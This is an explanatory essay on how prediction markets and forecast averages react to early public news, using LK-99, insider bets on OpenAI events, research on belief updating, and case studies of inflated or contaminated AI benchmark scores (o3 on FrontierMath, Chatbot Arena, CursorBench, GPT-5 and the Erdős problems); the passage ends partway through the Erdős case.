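On 1 August, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published calculations showing that LK-99 might share some features with known high-temperature superconductors, though only if its copper atoms sat in positions they do not naturally tend to occupy. The same day, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China posted a video of a flake of LK-99 partly lifting off above a magnet. Superconductors do this, but so do some ordinary materials, including a form of graphite. Prices on two prediction sites, Manifold and Polymarket, rose.

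On the same day, Metaculus closed its LK-99 question, *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), with the answer "no". The final estimate from 417 forecasters was a 10% chance of confirmation. The first independent attempt had failed, but a video of a floating flake was much more exciting than that result.

LK-99 prices peaked in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi and in the 40s on Manifold, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), but a Manifold employee remembered the price there staying "well below 40%". Prices were also volatile. In *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*, Saleem found Polymarket at 26% in early August and complained that bettors were too skeptical, citing "at least five" successful replications.

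None of those replications held up. On 15 August, *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests* (Harris, 2023) reported that independent researchers had found no evidence of room-temperature superconductivity. After "dozens of replication efforts", many specialists were confident that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor, according to *Nature* (quoted in University of Illinois, 2023). Manifold's price had fallen to 5% by 29 August (Manifold, *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor*, 2023).

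### What the traders were betting on

The questions posted on these sites differed, and the one closest to asking whether LK-99 was a superconductor was *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) on Manifold, which uses play money. Its creator wanted a convincing demonstration of zero resistance, of a sharp change in the material's physical state, and of the expulsion of magnetic fields known as the Meissner effect. A preprint was good enough, and the creator could consult experts or, if they disagreed, settle the market at a probability.

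Polymarket's LK-99 market required at least two replications by unaffiliated researchers before the end of 2023 to resolve "yes", according to the rule quoted in nishio's *Polymarket*. People who bet on "yes" could have lost even if the discovery was real, if the second laboratory had finished its replication in January 2024.

Kalshi's *SUPERCON* contract was stricter about publication and looser about the material. It required a paper in a leading peer-reviewed journal, from institutions other than the original team's, but the material "need not be LK-99". According to Manifold's *Room-temp superconductor reported in major journal by end of 2024?*, Kalshi didn't require normal pressure either.

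Metaculus asked about only the first replication attempt, which helps explain its lower number. Suppose there was a 25% chance that LK-99 was real, and a 40% chance that the first laboratory to try would replicate it if it was real. The right forecast would then have been 10% for the Metaculus question, ignoring false positives, but could have been close to 25% for "will anyone ever replicate it?" A second Metaculus question, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), opened on 1 August and ended at 0.1%.

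Because their rules differed so much, the prices on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi should not have matched closely, and their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than it looks. Alexander was at first "heartened" that two large markets were within one percentage point of each other on such a difficult question, as he wrote at the end of July in Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*. But traders who read the same posts and can see each other's prices will tend to agree whether or not they are right.

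### Did traders follow the excitement?

By late August, Alexander had concluded that the markets had been "dumb" and had followed media hype instead of expert opinion. The smartest physicists he knew had been very skeptical throughout. On Manifold, the largest bets on "no" came from people with strong forecasting records, two of the site's founders, and some well-known writers, while he found nobody comparable among the largest bettors on "yes". Manifold's use of play money could not fully explain the error, because the real-money markets had reached similar prices.

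In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that informed traders hadn't bet enough to outweigh people who wanted to bet on something exciting. He made about $30 on a $100 bet on Kalshi and would have bet more, but moving money onto the site took too long. Kalshi also capped each member's position at $25,000.

The Manifold employee, who had made the largest profit on the site's main LK-99 market, largely agreed. In a comment on the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the employee wrote that newcomers from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for about a week. Twice as many people bet on "yes" as on "no", and the price was still too high even though the "no" bettors staked about three times as much each. Manifold told its investors that LK-99 had brought 277,000 visitors in 30 days. The newsletter's author concluded that more trading had made the forecast worse, which challenges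 the expectation that larger markets will fix the problem.

Alexander's evidence has gaps, though. The physicists he knew may not represent the field, and the prominent "no" bettors were mostly good forecasters rather than experts on superconductors. One of them, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained in *My current LK99 questions* that he had based his first bets on nontechnical assumptions and his reading of market sentiment. When he later tried to do a proper Bayesian calculation, he felt too unsure of the important quantities to finish it. He was right to bet on "no", but he didn't add technical knowledge that the market lacked.

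### A forecast of 40% often ends in "no"

If a forecaster's 40% estimates are well calibrated, 60 out of every 100 such claims will turn out to be false, so LK-99's failure is by itself only weak evidence that 40% was too high. Failure was 95% likely if the right estimate at the peak was 5%, and 60% likely if it was 40%, a ratio of only about 1.6. Bush's victory in 2004 is similarly weak evidence that traders overreacted to the leak. It was about 1.8 times as probable if they should have ignored the leak and stayed at 55% as it was if 30% was correct.

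LK-99 seems less plausible in hindsight than it did at the time. Another commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective recalled that many experts had found it plausible, which is why laboratories were racing to copy it. Lowe was excited too, even though he knew the record of earlier claims.

It is better to judge the price by what the evidence supported on the day. If the preprints alone justified a 10% chance, reaching 40% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The Huazhong video was probably much weaker, for the same reason as the single leaked pass in the ten-test example. If 20 laboratories were trying, and each had a 5% chance of producing a misleading video from a sample that wasn't a superconductor, there was a 64% chance that at least one misleading video would appear even if the claim was false. The video would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6, enough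 to raise the estimate from 10% to 15%. The Berkeley calculations might justify adding a few more percentage points, and the failed first attempt should have lowered the estimate.

The 10%, the 20 laboratories and the 5% are guesses, and a trader who started at 25% could have reached 40% with a likelihood ratio of only 2. Still, the response to LK-99 looks more like an overreaction than the response to the 2004 exit polls does. In 2004 a large poll moved the price by less than its sample size seemed to warrant, while the LK-99 price rose on the kind of evidence that many laboratories could have produced by accident.

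### Traders who already knew

Some early price moves are caused by people who already know the outcome, so a forecaster who dismissed every early move as hype would miss real information. OpenAI dismissed an employee for betting on prediction markets, and that employee was probably not the only insider doing so. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 "on the right outcome", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired.

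Smaller cases follow the same pattern. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that a new account made more than $16,000 by betting on Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, according to The Information, which also describes suspicions about bets on Google.

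Markets have also been right to react quickly to an anonymous leak. In 2003 traders could bet on whether John Poindexter, a Pentagon official, would resign by the end of August. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe how the price rose from about 40 to around 80 within minutes of the first reports that cited Pentagon insiders, hours before the news was widely known. Poindexter sent his resignation letter in mid-August, so anyone who waited for official confirmation would have reacted nearly two weeks late.

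It is hard to say how often suspicious trades are right, because winning is part of what makes them suspicious. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found 152 accounts that had won 97.2% of their bets and made $8 million in Polymarket's military and defense markets. But the nonprofit had picked them from 556 accounts that shared a pattern of opening, winning a long-shot bet and often cashing out. If 10,000 people with no inside information each opened an account and placed one bet with a 35% chance of winning, about 3,500 would win by luck, and a search for new accounts that had won would find all 3,500 and none of the losers. The nonprofit's co-founder also warned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets, so some of the winners may have had no inside information.

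Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* lists criteria that Unusual Whales used to select the OpenAI bets, including the account's age, its history and the size of the bet. None of these depends on whether the bet won, so Unusual Whales' list should be less skewed toward winners, although the examples that newspapers report are still mostly winning bets.

The OpenAI bettors, if they were insiders, knew something that was already settled or nearly so, such as a launch date. Nobody had that kind of knowledge about LK-99 in July 2023. The people who leaked exit polls in 2004 knew what the polls showed, but not how the country had voted. An engineer who bets on an AI model's abilities similarly knows the test score but not what the model can do in practice. A sudden jump in the price of "OpenAI will release a model this week" therefore deserves more trust than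 an equal jump in the price of "this model can break into hardened systems by itself".

### Two cases that people remember because they failed

People still discuss these two episodes because the prices reversed so sharply. Markets that jump to 80% and turn out to be right are rarely analyzed afterward, and few people outside the field remember the bets on Poindexter. The two episodes are therefore limited evidence about markets in general.

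Suppose 100 markets jump to 40% after exciting news. If the prices are well calibrated, about 60 of these markets will end in "no". If traders overreact and the true chance is 20%, about 80 will. Both cases produce plenty of spectacular failures, so finding one is no evidence of overreaction. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to count the successes as well, preferably across many markets chosen before anyone knows the results. They can also test whether prices move back and forth more than sound forecasts should, but that too takes many price histories.

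These two failures show that neither real money, heavy trading nor agreement between several markets guarantees a price close to the truth, since each was present in at least one of the cases. An official who used the LK-99 market price as the probability in the cost rule would have crossed the 29% threshold for a temporary restriction, when the evidence probably justified a probability of about half that.

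Whether or not the earlier prices were reasonable, outsiders could soon check both claims against better evidence, and prices corrected when they did. The TradeSports price stayed near 30% for three hours and recovered because counted votes came in, not because traders reconsidered the exit polls. The LK-99 price fell as laboratories reported failed replications. For a rumor about an unreleased AI model, only the developer may be able to make such a check, so a mistaken price could last for months.

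## Why markets and averaged forecasts overweight early public news

Market prices and averaged forecasts are inaccurate mainly when many people misread the same news in the same direction, or when the averaging method counts that news more than once.

### Weak news and strong news

Laboratory studies usually find that people change their minds too little when they get new information, while studies of financial markets often find that investors change theirs too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that the strength of the information explains much of the difference. In their model, people can easily tell which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Knowing this, they adjust their estimate toward a moderate strength, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact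 to strong evidence.

The model measures the true strength of a signal, S, by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. A ratio of 1 has a strength of 0, and a ratio of 8 has a strength of about 2.1. On average, people respond as if the strength were:

perceived strength = k × S^β

A perfect reasoner would have k and β both equal to 1. If β is below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength.

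Augenblick and colleagues first tested this with 500 people and two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated how likely the card was to have come from each deck. The weakest signals should have moved an estimate from 50% to about 50.5%, but participants reacted as if these signals were more than twice as strong as they were. The strongest should have moved it to about 95%, but participants treated them as roughly two-thirds as strong as they were, equivalent to answering about 88%. The best fit was k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. Participants switched from overreacting to underreacting at a signal that should raise a 50% estimate to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In a follow-up with another 500 people and unequal starting probabilities, the switch came at 68%, a ratio of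 about 2.1.

In the second, more natural setting, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to update their estimate of a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, but the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

The other two settings were real markets: more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, and options on the S&P 500 index from 1996 to 2018. Researchers can't directly observe the strength of each piece of news in these markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time remaining as a proxy, since late news usually resolves more of the uncertainty about the outcome. Prices in both markets moved too much early and generally too little near the end. For the options, the change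 from too much movement to too little came about ten days before expiry.

The card results imply that overreacting to one weak AI leak distorts a forecast only slightly. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should raise a 10% estimate to 10.9%, and people who overreacted as much as the card players would raise it to 11.4%. But 20 separate reports of that strength should raise the estimate to 43%, and people who made the same mistake each time would reach 68%. The real gap may be smaller, because the players reacted less to several cards shown together than to one equally informative card.

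The same estimates imply that people react too little to strong evidence. A planned test result with a likelihood ratio of 8 should raise the estimate from 10% to 47%, but someone who updated as the card players did would raise it only to 34%. If the result was instead one leaked pass out of ten tests, it would justify an estimate of about 15%. Someone with the same habits who forgot the hidden tests and gave the pass a ratio of 8 would still reach 34%. Underreacting to strong evidence would therefore reduce the error from selection neglect but not eliminate it.

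How people react to evidence depends on more than its strength. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, found that people generally underreacted when there were two equally likely possibilities, but that most overreacted when there were three. People also overreacted to surprising news that went against their initial belief. Forecasters may therefore overreact more when asked whether a model is below High, at High or at Critical on OpenAI's scale than when asked a yes-or-no question, especially if hardly anyone expected Critical.

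The wording of the question can matter too. In experiments reported in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants saw one month's stock growth for an imaginary firm. When they estimated whether the firm was a good one, 61% of answers underreacted, but when they predicted its growth the next month from the same information, 54% overreacted. In one forecast in five, participants treated the firm as certain to be the type that the signal suggested. Forecasters may likewise react more to a leaked score when asked what a model will score on its next test than when asked whether it has the ability being tested.

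### One leak, counted a hundred times

Averaging forecasts can create an error even if every forecaster reasons perfectly. Suppose 100 forecasters are predicting the score an independent tester will give a model. All have read the same leaked score, and each also has one private clue that is as precise as the leak. They have no other information, so each forecaster correctly averages the two.

The mean of their forecasts gives the leak a weight of 1/2 and each private clue a weight of 1/200. But the group holds 101 equally good pieces of information, so the leak should have a weight of only 1/101. If the leaked score is 80 and the private clues average 40, the mean forecast is 60, while the best estimate is about 40.4. Adding 900 similar forecasters would leave the mean at about 60. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) calls this error shared-information bias and points out that it does not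 shrink as the crowd grows.

Reweighting the forecasts can't fully solve this. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight given to a forecast applies to both the shared and the private information in it. A median has much the same problem when a leak has moved all the forecasts in the same direction.

The example may overstate how much private information forecasters have. Hardly anyone outside a developer has independent information about an unreleased model. If the forecasters have only the leak, the mean has no private information to underweight. Agreement among 100 of them may then sound like confirmation, but it is no stronger evidence than one careful reading of the leak.

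### Adjustments that magnify a shared error

Some aggregators extremize, which means they push the average forecast further from 50%. This makes sense when forecasters hold separate evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different toss come up heads, and both correctly report a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4, so the average of the two reports is too close to 50%.

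A common way to extremize is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Doubling the logarithm squares the odds, so an average of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. That may be an improvement if the forecasters reached 70% from different evidence. But if they all moved to 70% because of one leak that justified only 55%, extremizing increases the error from 15 percentage points to about 29.

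Extremizing away from 50% also exaggerates swings in the middle of the scale. If a leak moves the average from 40% to 60%, the extremized forecast moves from 31% to 69%. Low forecasts become too low, since an average of 20% becomes about 6%. This can turn reasonable doubt about a dangerous ability into near-dismissal.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that aggregators should extremize less when forecasters' information overlaps more. Consistent with this, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that averages from teams of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) often need little or no extremizing, apparently because each member has already used most of the available information. An aggregator that normally extremizes should probably stop for a while after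 a leak that everyone has read.

The right correction for a market price may depend on the market's subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so moving them toward 0% or 100% would tend to improve them. But the pattern varies with the subject and the time left before a market settles, so applying a correction from political markets to AI markets is risky.

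Recency weighting, by contrast, amplifies the first reaction to a leak but can also speed up the correction. An aggregator such as Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight so that stale ones don't hold the average back. If 100 forecasters start at 10% and 20 of them move to 40% in the week of a leak, an equally weighted average rises to 16%. If forecasts from the past week count four times as much as older ones, the average rises to 25%. If someone refutes the leak the next week and ten of the 20 return to 10%, the equally weighted average falls only to 13%, while the recency-weighted one falls to about 12%.

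Giving recent forecasts more weight makes an average respond faster to both a false leak and its refutation. This is worthwhile if someone can check the claim within days, but not if the refutation might take months. The people who update first are also likely to be those whom the leak impressed most, since someone who thinks it changes nothing has little reason to submit a new forecast. Some of them may also be giving too little weight to what they believed before. In the model in *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019), people who do this follow the most recent signals instead of settling on an answer.

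### Why informed traders may leave a wrong price alone

A trader who spots an overreaction may not have enough money to correct the price. Suppose "Yes" costs $0.40 and a trader with $2,000 correctly believes the chance is 20%. Buying "No" at $0.60 is a good bet, because each share is worth $0.80 on average. It still loses one time in five, so the trader would be unwise to stake everything on it. If "Yes" then rises to $0.50, "No" is an even better bet, but the trader may have no money left to buy it.

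Slow funding kept Scott Alexander from betting more against LK-99. Such delays matter most right after a leak, when the market's error may be largest. Enthusiasts face the same delays, but regular traders may have their money tied up in other markets when the news breaks.

Traders have little reason to correct small errors in a market that settles far in the future. If "Yes" costs $0.10 when the true chance is 5%, a "No" share costs $0.90 and is worth $0.95 on average. That is a gain of 5.6%, or about 2.7% a year if the market settles in two years. Unless the site pays interest on the stake, a savings account may be more attractive. The larger error, a price of 40% when the true chance is 20%, would still return about 15% a year, so traders have a reason to correct it, though they may have to hold their shares while the error grows.

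The gap between buying and selling prices also deters traders. If the highest offer to buy a share is $0.34 and the lowest offer to sell one is $0.40, someone who knows that it is worth $0.38 can't profit by accepting either. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) found predictable errors in Kalshi's prices for 1,438 basketball games, which traders could not easily exploit after paying the gap.

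But the errors they found were underreactions. When events in a game changed a team's estimated chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the price moved by only about 6.4 points in the same minute, then kept drifting in the same direction over the next several minutes. Mistakes in the estimated chances could explain part of the initial shortfall, but the later drift suggests that prices were slow to adjust. Eye-catching events, such as a change of lead, produced larger underreactions in thinly traded markets.

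This is a serious counterexample to the idea that markets always overweight exciting public news. But a basketball score is unusually clear evidence. Everyone sees the whole score, no one chooses which baskets to report, and bettors have watched thousands of similar games. A trader who reads that an unreleased model "does most of the hacking set" has to guess how strong the evidence is as well as react to it. The basketball study is more informative about thin trading, which is normal in AI markets and can delay both justified price changes and corrections.

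### Testing for overreaction without knowing the right answer

Researchers can't calculate the right price for most real questions, but they can check whether forecasts move too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) bases its test on the fact that a sound forecaster can't expect to revise upward or downward. A forecaster who expects to be at 30% tomorrow should already be at 30% today.

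They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. This is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because the next forecast must equal the current one on average, a little algebra gives:

average of (new p − old p)² = old p(1 − p) − average of new p(1 − p)

Adding up the steps shows that, over any period, the expected sum of the squared changes, which Augenblick and Rabin call movement, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a group of forecasters shows more movement than this on average, they are revising their forecasts more than what they learn justifies.

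For example, a hypothetical forecast starts at 20%, rises to 45% after a leak, falls to 5% after a failed test and ends at 0%. Its movement is 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.05², or 0.225. Its uncertainty falls from 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16, to zero, so the forecast moved about 40% more than the expected 0.16.

That doesn't prove the forecaster overreacted, because the rule applies only to averages. Someone forecasting whether two fair coin tosses will both come up heads should start at 25%. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, the correct forecasts go from 25% to 50% to 0%. Their movement is about 0.31, which is more than the starting uncertainty of 0.19. If the first toss is tails, the movement is only 0.06. Movement equals the starting uncertainty only when averaged over all the possible results.

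A single path would have to move an extreme amount to be good evidence of overreaction. If forecasts that start at 20% are rational, at most one path in 20 can have movement above 3.2, since otherwise the average movement would exceed 0.16. The invented path's movement is only 0.225. The price histories of LK-99 and the 2004 election are also single paths. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use their main statistical test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. For questions that start at 20%, that requires at least about 19 resolved questions, and detecting a modest overreaction would take more.

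They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters showed 20% more movement than they should have. But in Betfair's sports markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, since the later study of Betfair found too much movement early in games and too little late.

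Noise has to be removed from prices before testing them for overreaction. A price that bounces 45 times between $0.34 and $0.40 without any news has a movement of 0.16, as much as a question starting at 20% should have in its whole life. A thinly traded AI market could therefore fail the test even if nobody had overreacted. Excess movement also doesn't identify its cause, since both neglecting earlier beliefs and overestimating the news produce it.

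### What aggregators could change

Double counting has the most direct remedy, which is to ask forecasters what they know separately from what everyone knows. In experiments with small groups, *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* found that double counting sometimes made the group's forecast worse than having no information. When people reported the public information separately, the researchers could subtract the extra copies of it, and the corrected forecasts performed well compared with an information market.

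Palley and Soll devised a version for forecasters who can't easily separate shared from private information. Each person gives their own forecast and predicts the average of the others' forecasts. In the earlier example, with a leaked score of 80 and private clues averaging 40, forecasters' own answers average 60. They expect others to be closer to the leak, because everybody has seen it, so their predictions of the others' forecasts average 70. The gap of 10 shows that the shared information is pulling forecasts upward. Rilling's method moves the average away from the predictions by twice the gap, from 60 to 40, which is almost exactly right here.

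Rilling tested this on data from 12 experiments, in which people estimated calories, grocery prices, the results of college basketball games and other quantities. The method beat the simple mean in all 12, and by a statistically significant margin in ten. The typical error fell by about a quarter on the easiest general-knowledge questions, but by at most 3% on basketball games, the only real future events in the set. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also reports a small gain from such methods on basketball games, about 1%. These basketball results are a more cautious guide to how much such methods might improve AI forecasts.

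These methods correct double counting but not a shared misreading. If everyone has only the leak and thinks it is five times as strong as it is, their own forecasts will match their predictions of other people's, leaving no gap to correct.

Aggregators could instead give more weight to people with good records, who may judge the strength of evidence better. They could also give less weight to people who have repeatedly swung back and forth, since Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. But it is hard to get enough relevant history. Someone with an excellent record on elections may have little idea what a score on a hacking test means, and few questions about unreleased models have been settled.

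If forecasters have no track records, researchers can score them by comparing their answers with those of their peers, as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) proposes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a test in which dropping the 90% of forecasters with the lowest such scores slightly improved accuracy in many datasets. After a leak, though, forecasters might score well because they share the crowd's mistake.

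Officials who use a market price could wait a few days after a leak or average the price over a week. A price that spends six days at 10% and one at 40% averages about 14%. The Betfair result offers some indirect support for this approach, because price movement there looked reasonable only after the researchers filtered out rapid changes. But filtering out noise that lasts minutes is very different from correcting an error that lasts weeks. Averaging also obscures a justified jump for as long as a mistaken one. Officials could reasonably use the current price for minor steps, such as demanding test records, and require a sustained price before taking a major one.

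### Several modest reports can be strong evidence

All these precautions could lead officials to dismiss a series of reports that should alarm them. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, asked people how likely a newborn is to have a very rare genetic trait after testing positive on two tests, A and B. Of the babies who test positive on A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on B, 20% do. The test results are independent given whether a baby has the trait.

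If 1% of babies have the trait, the answer is 98.3%. Test A alone raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 7 to 3, or 70%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 231. Test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, or 20%, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives about 58 to 1. Only 1% to 3% of respondents answered questions of this type correctly. Many averaged the two percentages, which gives 45%, or chose the higher one.

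A ratio of 25 is very strong by the standards of the card experiment, although Piccione and Rubinstein describe the signals as weak. Test B looks weak only because the trait is so rare that even strong evidence leaves it unlikely. A report that raises the probability of a dangerous ability from 1% to 20% could look just as unimpressive to an official who had forgotten that the probability started at 1%.

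The same thing can happen with weaker evidence. If an official starts at 10%, three independent reports with likelihood ratios of 3 should raise the estimate to 75%. But if three forecasters each saw a different one of those reports, the average of their forecasts would be only 25%, which is too low to trigger a temporary restriction on the earlier ladder of responses. Averaging would be right only if the reports shared a source, so officials need to find out where each one came from.

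## How early claims about AI models have held up

A forecaster who can't estimate a leak's likelihood ratio may want to know how often such claims have turned out to be true. Six well-known claims about AI models can't establish that rate, but they show what kinds of mistakes to expect.

| Early claim | What the public didn't know | Who reacted | Time until a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
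| OpenAI, December 2024: o3 solves 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | How much computing power the model used, and that OpenAI had most of the solutions | The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* | About 4 months | The released o3 scored about 10% in a different setup |
| Leading developers, early 2025: high ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | How many versions each developer had tried | Researchers, many of them at a competitor | 1 to 2 months | Trying many versions raises a rating, but by a disputed amount |
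| OpenAI executive, October 2025: GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems | Other people had already published solutions | Mathematicians and the head of Google DeepMind | Days at most | GPT-5 had found existing papers |
| Leaked Anthropic draft, March 2026: Claude Mythos is "far ahead" at hacking | Scores and test conditions | Investors, who sold shares in security companies | Under 3 weeks | UK government testers confirmed an advance, but only on networks without active defenders |
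| Cursor, July 2026: Grok 4.5 scores 66.7% on CursorBench, a coding test | How much an error in the training data helped | Reviewers | Cursor disclosed the error at launch | The size of the advantage is still unknown |
| More than two dozen sources, November 2026: some unreleased models are too dangerous to release | Scores, tests and documents | Anthropic and OpenAI | No check yet | Unresolved |

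### Why o3 had two scores

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that on 20 December 2024, before releasing o3, OpenAI announced that the model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released model and got a score of about 10%, according to Crouse in *OpenAI's o3*.

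BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, explains that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched Epoch's result. The higher score was genuine, but OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that it took "aggressive test-time compute", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said that every released version of o3 used less computing power than that one.

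Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests further reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and it ran the model on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if OpenAI's 180 problems were all among the 290 and included all 29 that the model solved, its score on them would have been only 16%.

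The right score depends on the question. Someone forecasting what customers could do with o3 should have relied on the lower score, while an official worried about what OpenAI could do with its best version and plenty of computing power had more reason to look at the higher one.

But that official couldn't have ruled out that OpenAI's access to the benchmark had inflated o3's score. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but a 50-problem holdout set, which Epoch was still finalizing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. Having the solutions doesn't mean that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but it made the December score harder for outsiders to trust.

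Independent testers can understate a model's ability without meaning to. In November 2025, Epoch raised its test's limit on how much text models could process per problem tenfold, because newer models kept reaching it. In January 2026, it raised several models' scores after finding a mistake in its grading. A wrong answer key can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected errors in 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12 in a June 2026 review, 42% in total.

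### The best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models and two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena. This voting site, now called Arena, settles some of Kalshi's AI markets. The paper found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

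Singh and colleagues tested how much this could help by submitting two identical copies of one small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

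In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators disputed the findings, pointing out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. The objection is fair because the margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

A developer can still exploit noise by picking the highest score. With margins of error that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena calculated a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

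Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, reports a simulation with identical versions in which the gain was about a tenth as large.

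Developers test versions that differ from one another, so identical versions don't represent their practice well. If users prefer one version, it will keep its lead however many new votes are cast. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But a developer may choose the version that best suits Arena's voters, and that version may be no better at anything else. A forecaster who sees such a score should believe that voters like the model but be slower to conclude that it has become more capable in general.

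Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers may still test several versions privately. If they later release one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. That should remove most of the luck, but Arena still shares the private results only with the developer, so readers don't learn how many versions scored lower.

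### A contaminated score that came with a warning

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding ability, so the company left that score out of its launch results.

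Cursor still shows the score on the test's own leaderboard, with Grok 4.5 in seventh place at 66.7%. An asterisk leads to the same warning, with a note that the exact effect is unclear. Cursor handled the problem well, but people who copy the ranking into a chart may leave out the asterisk.

Other results also suggest that scores depend on who runs the test. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62% on a version of the coding test DeepSWE run by the model's provider and 53% on a neutral version. The two versions are numbered 1.0 and 1.1, so changes to the test may explain some of the gap.

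Contamination of this kind is common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company examined could reproduce some of that coding test's original solutions or details of its problem statements. A score on an old public test may therefore be too high even if the developer did nothing unusual.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of math problems, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

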